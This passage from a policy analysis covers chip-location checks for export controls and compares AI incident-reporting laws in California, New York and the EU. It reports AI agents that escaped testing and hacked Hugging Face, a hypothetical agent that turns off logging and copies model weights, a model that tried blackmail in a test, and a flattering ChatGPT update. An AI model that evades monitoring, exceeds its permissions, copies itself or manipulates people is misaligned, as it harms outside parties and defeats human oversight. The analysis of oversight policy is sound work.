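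Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation is weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia has announced that it will make foreign neoclouds use a tool that verifies the location of their chips, which it would be unlikely to do if the basic idea were infeasible. A fairer complaint is that the technology is untested, since the tool was built for customers who want to monitor their own equipment, while smugglers want to avoid monitoring. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

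Security specialists worry that any new function on a chip gives hackers something to attack. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers and hostile governments. A chip that only signs a random number is much less dangerous than one that an official can switch off remotely, and the bill doesn't direct the department to require a remote off switch. But flaws in the signing software could still expose the key or let an intruder in. Huizenga's text calls for a specific analysis of new vulnerabilities only in the assessment due two years after enactment, a year after the first mechanisms become compulsory. It would be sensible to do that analysis before requiring the mechanisms.

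Spoofing is a reason to combine several methods, and perhaps to publish the software so that outsiders can look for flaws. A check can be useful even if it can be defeated. If extracting a key takes a specialist several days and sometimes destroys the chip, smuggling 10 chips may still be feasible, but smuggling 10,000 becomes slow and expensive. Under the text, the department would estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale, though again only in the later assessment.

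Foreign buyers may also distrust American chips that report their location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Buyers in friendly countries could have similar fears, especially if Congress goes beyond location tracking. Foster told his interviewer that he plans a stricter bill requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect. That requirement would be close to a kill switch and would give buyers a much stronger reason to object.

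For now, buyers in Southeast Asia have to weigh location checks against the licence requirements they already face. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, complained to Martin that the November rule was "vilifying an entire region" and slowing honest customers. He was much more positive about Fleet Intelligence and said his company would adopt it if that helped customers get approval. One interview is weak evidence about the whole market, but it suggests that some buyers would accept tracking in exchange for faster access to chips. The bill asks the department to recommend where it could loosen export controls for products that have the mechanisms.

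Supporters of the bill also argue that BIS has no good alternative. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says the agency cannot keep up with smuggling at its current scale. That is hard to dispute given the agency's small staff, but the same staff would have to follow up on the failed checks.

### Other ways to change the calculation

In the earlier formula, a firm reports when p(F + S) is greater than r + S, where p is the detection probability, F the penalty for concealment, r the penalty after a report and S the lost sales. Each proposal changes a different part of the formula.

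| Proposal | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report failed checks | Raises F for a seller that would otherwise owe nothing | Works only if someone else can see the result |
| Notice of every sale to BIS | Raises p | BIS has to analyse the data |
| Auditors whom the seller doesn't choose | Raises p, including for firms that never look | Cost, and access to foreign sites |
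| Immunity for prompt reports about customers | Lowers r | The seller still loses the customer |
| Looser export rules for verified chips | Lowers S | BIS has to keep its promise after a bad report |

If sellers had to report every sale, they would no longer decide which customers looked suspicious enough to mention. They already file reports on some licence-free sales under the November rule. Huizenga's text goes further by allowing the department to keep a record of where every covered chip is and who is using it, and to demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chip. If Nvidia, the server maker and the data centre each reported the same chips, BIS could check their reports against each other. The DEA had similar records for opioids but rarely searched them, so BIS would need analysts as well as data. Rehman wants the record to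 be compulsory, and it probably should be, because it would be useful even if the location technology worked less well than hoped.

Independent auditors would help most with firms that choose not to look for diversion, because the auditors' findings don't depend on whether the firm looks. The bill allows on-site audits but doesn't say who picks or pays the auditor. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that this matters a great deal. BIS could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund, and send a second team to repeat some of the visits. Sellers could make access for auditors a condition of every sale, which would avoid some of the diplomatic difficulty of sending American officials abroad. A fee of $20 on each of a million exported chips would raise $20 million a year. If a visit cost $25,000, that would pay for 800 visits, ten times as many as one officer could make.

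With immunity, a seller that quickly reported a customer for diversion would face no penalty for its own part in it. In the earlier calculation for chips, with future sales equal to the past sale, replacing a penalty of half the maximum with immunity cuts the detection probability needed to make a seller report from 52% to 5% for a server maker, and from 63% to 26% for a chip designer. At a detection probability of 6%, immunity would be just enough to get the server maker to report, but not the chip designer. If better checks raised the probability to 30%, both would report with immunity, but neither would without it.

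Immunity doesn't benefit a seller that has no liability, so it needs to be paired with a duty to report. It could also reward a seller that helped to arrange the diversion and confessed after being paid. BIS could reduce that risk by limiting immunity to reports made within, say, ten days of a failed check, and by excluding firms whose senior managers knew about the scheme. In a case like the one prosecutors allege at Super Micro, however, that exclusion would give other managers less reason to report the scheme.

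## Frontier AI developers: reporting their own incidents

A smuggled chip may fail to respond to a ping, which gives outsiders some evidence of diversion. When an AI model misbehaves inside the company that trained it, outsiders may have nothing to check, so the authorities depend on the company to tell them. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already require frontier developers to report some incidents, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will do so from January 2027.

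In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

### The reporting duties compared

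| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same categories | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
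| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred, with a separate rule for imminent danger | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority if the danger is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
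| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests, but the state may share reports with other agencies | Developers report to the state, not to the public | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
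| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically, and Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* describes incident categories that closely match California's. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports the penalties.

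New York gives developers less time to report than California does, but the period may start later. Under Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company that investigates for two months before deciding could still report on time. The amended law gives the Department of Financial Services wide power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department might be able to limit how long a developer may take to decide.

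The EU's reporting duty applies to developers of general-purpose models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. The Act gives little detail on how to report, so a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, supplies it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission can fine developers that break the Act, whether deliberately or negligently.

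The American laws also face opposition from the federal government. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override state AI laws through the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the proposal out of the bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists California's laws among its targets. The Federal Communications Commission has also asked whether it could override such laws, and more than 20 attorneys general opposed the inquiry in a letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). As of early December 2026, none of these efforts appears to have displaced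 SB 53's reporting rules.

A federal reporting system could replace the state ones without litigation. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, even if the reports never reach California. New York's office can do much the same, according to Davis Polk.

### What SB 53 leaves out

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "critical safety incident" as any of these events:

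- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

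Under California's AI safety law, if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft until the stolen copy had injured someone. By then the thieves might have had the model for months. The legislature chose this limit when it amended the bill to restrict some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to a California Assembly analysis. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's overall weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

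A catastrophic risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a gang personally directs a model to rob a hundred companies, the thefts therefore fall outside the definition, however much the gang steals.

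If agents hack another company without hurting anyone, as OpenAI's did, the hack could be reportable only as deception. This is the one category that doesn't require harm, and it depends on the developer's own judgement. If a model doing routine engineering work deletes the record of a command it had no permission to run, the security team may see an attempt to avoid monitoring, while the engineers who trained the model may see a clumsy effort to tidy up files. Even if everyone agrees that the model was hiding something, someone must decide whether this shows a "materially" higher risk of catastrophe. The law doesn't specify how large an increase is material or who at the company should decide.

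The state never sees a developer's decision not to report an incident, and SB 53 does not require the developer to keep a record of its reasoning for inspectors. The FDA does require this of a medical device maker that decides its product was not to blame. A developer that does report only has to give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model.

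Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if model weights escaped or were stolen, even if no one was injured. But the event still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so SB 1047 would also have depended on a disputed adverb, as SB 53 does.

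A developer with no incident to report can still violate SB 53 by making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, if it is a large developer, by failing to follow its own published safety framework. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including one about loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Holding companies to their promises makes those promises more credible but also encourages companies to promise less.

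The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents too, but the law sets no civil penalty if it doesn't.

### One incident under three laws

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that one of its agents has copied a model's weights to a rented server. The agent was supposed to be fixing software, and it turned off a logging tool before making the copy. Staff delete the copy three days later. As far as they can tell, nobody else obtained it and nobody suffered any harm.

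In California, neither the copying nor the loss of control is reportable in itself, because neither injured anyone. The agent probably deceived its developer outside a test designed to make it do so. The developer must report by 16 March if it concludes that this deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, but it need not report at all if it decides that the agent turned off the tool only because the tool was slowing it down.

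New York's definition leads to the same question, but a developer that answered it on 12 April would have until 15 April to report.

In the EU, the code specifically counts a model copying its own weights to an outside computer as a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory would have to report by 6 March. A company that had not signed could argue that it did not have to report, because the Act's own definition requires actual harm.

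If the agent also destroyed $40 million of other customers' data on the rented server, this would probably count as serious harm to property in the EU, even for a company that has not signed the code. In California the damage would be well below the $1 billion threshold, and the developer's duty to report would still depend on how "materially" is interpreted.

### What a developer loses by reporting

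Besides losing customers, a developer that reports an incident may have to delay a release. If the product would bring in $2 billion a year, each week of delay costs about $38 million in revenue, though some customers may buy later. Investors may pay less for the company's shares, and lawmakers may use the report to justify stricter rules.

OpenAI faced some of these consequences after July. Fifteen states jointly demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued a subpoena (CBS News, 2026, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He sued the company on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accusing OpenAI of misleading the public about the safety of its products (Huo, 2026, *California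 sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI also paused training of its latest models while it reviewed other incidents, in which agents went beyond their instructions on federal government websites (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*).

Some of this harm to OpenAI comes from the incident rather than from disclosing it. The agents had attacked another company for days, so OpenAI could not count on keeping the attack secret, and a failed cover-up would probably have harmed it more than disclosure did.

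Under the reporting formula, a developer has little financial reason to report an incident that only insiders know about. The table shows how likely detection must be before reporting pays for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. It assumes that the developer would pay no penalty after reporting, and would lose the same amount of business whether it reported the incident or the authorities found out.

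| Maximum penalty for silence | $10 million of lost business | $200 million of lost business |
|---|---|---|
| California, $1 million | 91% | 99.5% |
| New York, later violation, $3 million | 77% | 98.5% |
| EU, $600 million | 1.6% | 25% |

The American fines barely affect the decision to report. In California, a developer that concealed an incident might also have made a misleading statement and broken its own framework, but the three violations together would cost it at most $3 million. The EU's maximum fine is large enough to matter, though the Commission may impose far less. If the fine were a tenth of the maximum, the developer that stood to lose $200 million would report only if the chance of detection exceeded 77%.

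Confidentiality greatly strengthens the incentive to report. California runs a private portal for these reports, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and customers don't automatically learn of a filing. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a confidential report becomes public and costs the developer $200 million. Reporting then costs $10 million on average. If the developer concealed the incident and the attorney general discovered it and sued, the developer would lose the full $200 million plus a $1 million fine. Reporting would be cheaper than concealment once the chance of detection exceeded about 5%, even with such a small fine. Banks file suspicious activity reports under a similar arrangement.

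Reporting an incident costs a developer more if the state can act on the report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out a November 2026 plan that would expand incident reporting and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. Suppose that whenever the state learned of an incident, from the developer or otherwise, there was a 10% chance that it would order a shutdown costing $1 billion. The threshold in the confidential example would rise from 5% to about 37%. The state would then need heavier penalties for failing to report or better ways to detect incidents, though this isn't a reason to do without emergency powers.

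In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards" (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its mind about the danger. It also had a commercial reason to want a broader duty, since it had already been harmed by disclosing and its rivals would then have to disclose similar incidents. When every developer must report, customers have less reason to leave one that reports an incident for one that has kept quiet about its own.

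### Who would find out

The evidence of an incident at a developer is in logs that the company owns and can delete, and perhaps only a few employees understand them. Many of those employees hold shares in the company, so a damaging report would also cost them money.

A developer may not know what happened in its own incident. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack involved one or two agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 had taken part over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Establishing this required reading a great deal of machine-written text.

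SB 53's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, even if it could have discovered it sooner. A company that doesn't read its logs therefore has no duty to report incidents it would have found there. SB 53 does require large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents. A developer that promised to review its logs and didn't would be in violation, but each developer decides how much review to promise.

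Employees are probably the best source of information about incidents. If 20 people know about an incident and each has a 2% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is 33%. If each person's chance falls to 1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. Anything that frightens safety staff could therefore make concealment much safer for the company.

### What has come to light

There is no public count of incident reports made under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries beginning in January 2027, but it will combine the reports and remove the companies' names. New York's reporting requirement has not taken effect, and the EU's AI Office does not seem to have published any figures. A summary showing no incidents could mean that nothing met the definition, that developers failed to notice incidents, or that they noticed them and did not report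 them.

Developers have been fairly open about their customers' misconduct. Since 2024 OpenAI has regularly published reports on the propagandists, fraudsters and hackers it has banned. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. SB 53 was not yet in force and would not have required that report anyway, because people chose the targets and the damage was far below $1 billion.

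A developer that reports other people's misuse of its model gets some credit for catching it, and an account of how much a hacker achieved with the model also advertises the model. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic's report left out the technical details that defenders needed. But customers also learn from these reports that the developer's safeguards failed, and the warnings can help other companies. A developer deserves some credit for publishing them, but they are weak evidence of whether it would admit to a failure of its own.

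The record on developers' own failures is thinner, and outsiders could already see many of the failures that developers admitted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said some of its testers had felt something was slightly off before the release, but millions of users had already noticed the flattery. The victim of the Hugging Face attack could have disclosed it. By the end of September 2026, Ortutay's timeline covered incidents involving models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, and Newsom's office referred to "dozens" of incidents in which models had escaped testing and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

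One exception came in May 2025, when Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had tried to blackmail a fictional engineer during a test. Nobody outside the company would probably have discovered this. Publishing the result was candid, although misbehaviour in a staged test damages a developer's reputation less than a model's escape would.

A security breach at OpenAI in early 2023 became public only when The New York Times reported it in July 2024. A hacker had entered an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual with no connection to a foreign government. An employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo to the board saying the company was doing too little to stop foreign spies, and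 OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the memo was a major reason, which OpenAI denied.

OpenAI could make the same decision today without breaking SB 53, because the hacker reached employees' conversations, not model weights, and injured no one. The company may have been right that the hacker had no foreign backing, but the FBI had no opportunity to check.

Even a voluntary disclosure can be incomplete. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as the outside reviews. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) still ran under a headline that advertised a list of what the company had not disclosed.

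### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids a developer to punish a covered employee for reporting concerns if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and share the reports with its directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in the report.

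The rules on evidence favour employees. An employee who sues needs to show that reporting was probably one of the reasons for the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and make the company pay the employee's legal fees. Unlike whistleblowers in the SEC's reward programme, employees receive no share of a fine, though even 10% of a $1 million penalty would be little compensation for losing a career.

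The law protects few people, however, because it covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer on another team who finds a hidden log must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of legal violations. Since SB 53 leaves many serious incidents unregulated, an employee could expose something alarming that broke no law.

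#### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the information was.

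Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI also responded to this claim in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

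The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company that holds valuable secrets can reasonably discipline employees who mishandle them, and it may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. But OpenAI's explanation is too vague for an outsider to test, and the three employees' work included talking to the investigators of the company's most embarrassing incident. Either way, other employees may become more cautious because they can't tell what the three did wrong.

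SB 53 might not have helped the researchers even if their account is entirely correct. It protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate the problem. METR is none of these. An employee who tells an outside evaluator about a danger therefore gets less protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if the company has asked the evaluator to look for that danger.

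### Borrowing from aviation

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), prepared by a group of experts for Governor Newsom, recommended a system for reporting adverse events from AI. One model is the system NASA has run for American aviation since 1976. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and removes the names before anyone else sees the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for a person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

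The case for copying this system is that reports go to an agency that doesn't punish anyone. In the reporting formula, this lowers the penalty after a report, and confidentiality reduces the lost sales. Pilots send NASA many thousands of reports a year, most of them about incidents in which nobody was hurt. An engineer at an AI company could similarly explain how an agent got around a safeguard, and other developers could check their own safeguards for the same weakness.

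Aviation differs from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. A pilot who reports a confusing runway sign loses nothing if the airport replaces it and is safer as a result, whereas an AI developer may be reporting a fault in its most profitable product. Aviation authorities also have radar, flight recorders and independent accident investigators to supplement no-fault reports, while a government might have almost no other source of information about AI incidents. And there are so few frontier developers that removing a company's name from a report may not hide its identity from anyone in the field.

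A blanket amnesty could also protect reckless developers. One way to limit this would be to follow aviation, which excludes crimes and accidents. A developer could receive immunity for promptly reporting an unintentional failure that harmed nobody outside the company, while the attorney general could still pursue a developer that ignored repeated warnings. Immunity would matter little at present because California's fines are so small, but it would become more valuable if the state raised them.

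### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an AI agent obtaining a password for a power company's systems and never using it. SB 53 covers very few of these. The legislature found that prompt reports let the government respond to emerging threats, but three of the law's four definitions of an incident apply only after somebody has been harmed. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) conclude that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

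Reports of near misses are more useful for preventing a disaster than reports of serious harm, because near misses are more common and come before the disaster. If one escape in 200 leads to serious harm, a regulator that hears only about the harmful ones learns nothing from the other 199. A developer also has less to lose by admitting a near miss than by admitting a catastrophe.

The state could receive too many reports. If a company runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitoring software flags one in 10,000 as suspicious, reporting every flag would send the state 100 reports a day from that company alone. The important ones would be as hard to find as they are among the defensive reports banks file. But letting the developer choose which near misses are serious would bring back the dispute about "materially".

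Specific triggers would reduce both problems. A developer might have to report any agent that reached a computer outside its test environment without permission, any unauthorised copy of frontier model weights, and any case in which a model disabled its own monitoring for more than a few minutes. An auditor could check the logs for these events. Some reports would be trivial, and developers might design their tests to stay just outside the triggers, so the state would have to revise the list often.

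Confidentiality matters here too, because developers will be slower to decide that an escape took place if the attorney general can use a report of a harmless one to sue them. The California Legislature assigned the reports to the Office of Emergency Services but let it share them with other state agencies, without promising that those agencies won't use them against the developer.

### Evaluators inside the company

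An outside evaluator with access to a developer's logs could find incidents that the developer overlooked or preferred not to classify. Newsom issued an order in September 2026 asking state agencies to consider embedded auditors, according to Moses. The recommendations that followed in November call for mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, but they are not law. California's existing audit laws set standards for AI auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Moses notes that a new bill normally takes effect the following January unless two thirds of the legislature votes to speed it up.

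METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what such access can achieve. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and established that the attack was far larger than earlier accounts had suggested. An evaluator who was there permanently might have noticed the message board before the agents attacked anyone.

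METR's investigation also shows the limits of access that depends on the company's consent. METR could investigate only because OpenAI allowed it, and OpenAI could remove material from the report, although METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. An anonymous reader who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. The comment is not evidence that the terms distorted the findings.

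Permanent evaluators also have drawbacks. Each one is another person who could leak model weights or trade secrets. Few people have the necessary skills, and developers can usually pay them more. An evaluator who spends years in the same office may start to see the company's problems as its managers do. One who depends on the company for fees or access has the same reason to be lenient as the factory auditors in Gujarat had. The state would therefore do better to choose the evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

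The evaluators would also need to hear from employees. After the OpenAI dismissals, a careful employee might show an evaluator only what a lawyer had approved. The legislature could extend SB 53's protections to disclosures made to evaluators, and forbid developers from punishing employees who answer evaluators' questions truthfully. It could also require evaluators to report certain incidents directly to the state, so that the company would no longer be the only one deciding whether a risk had materially increased.
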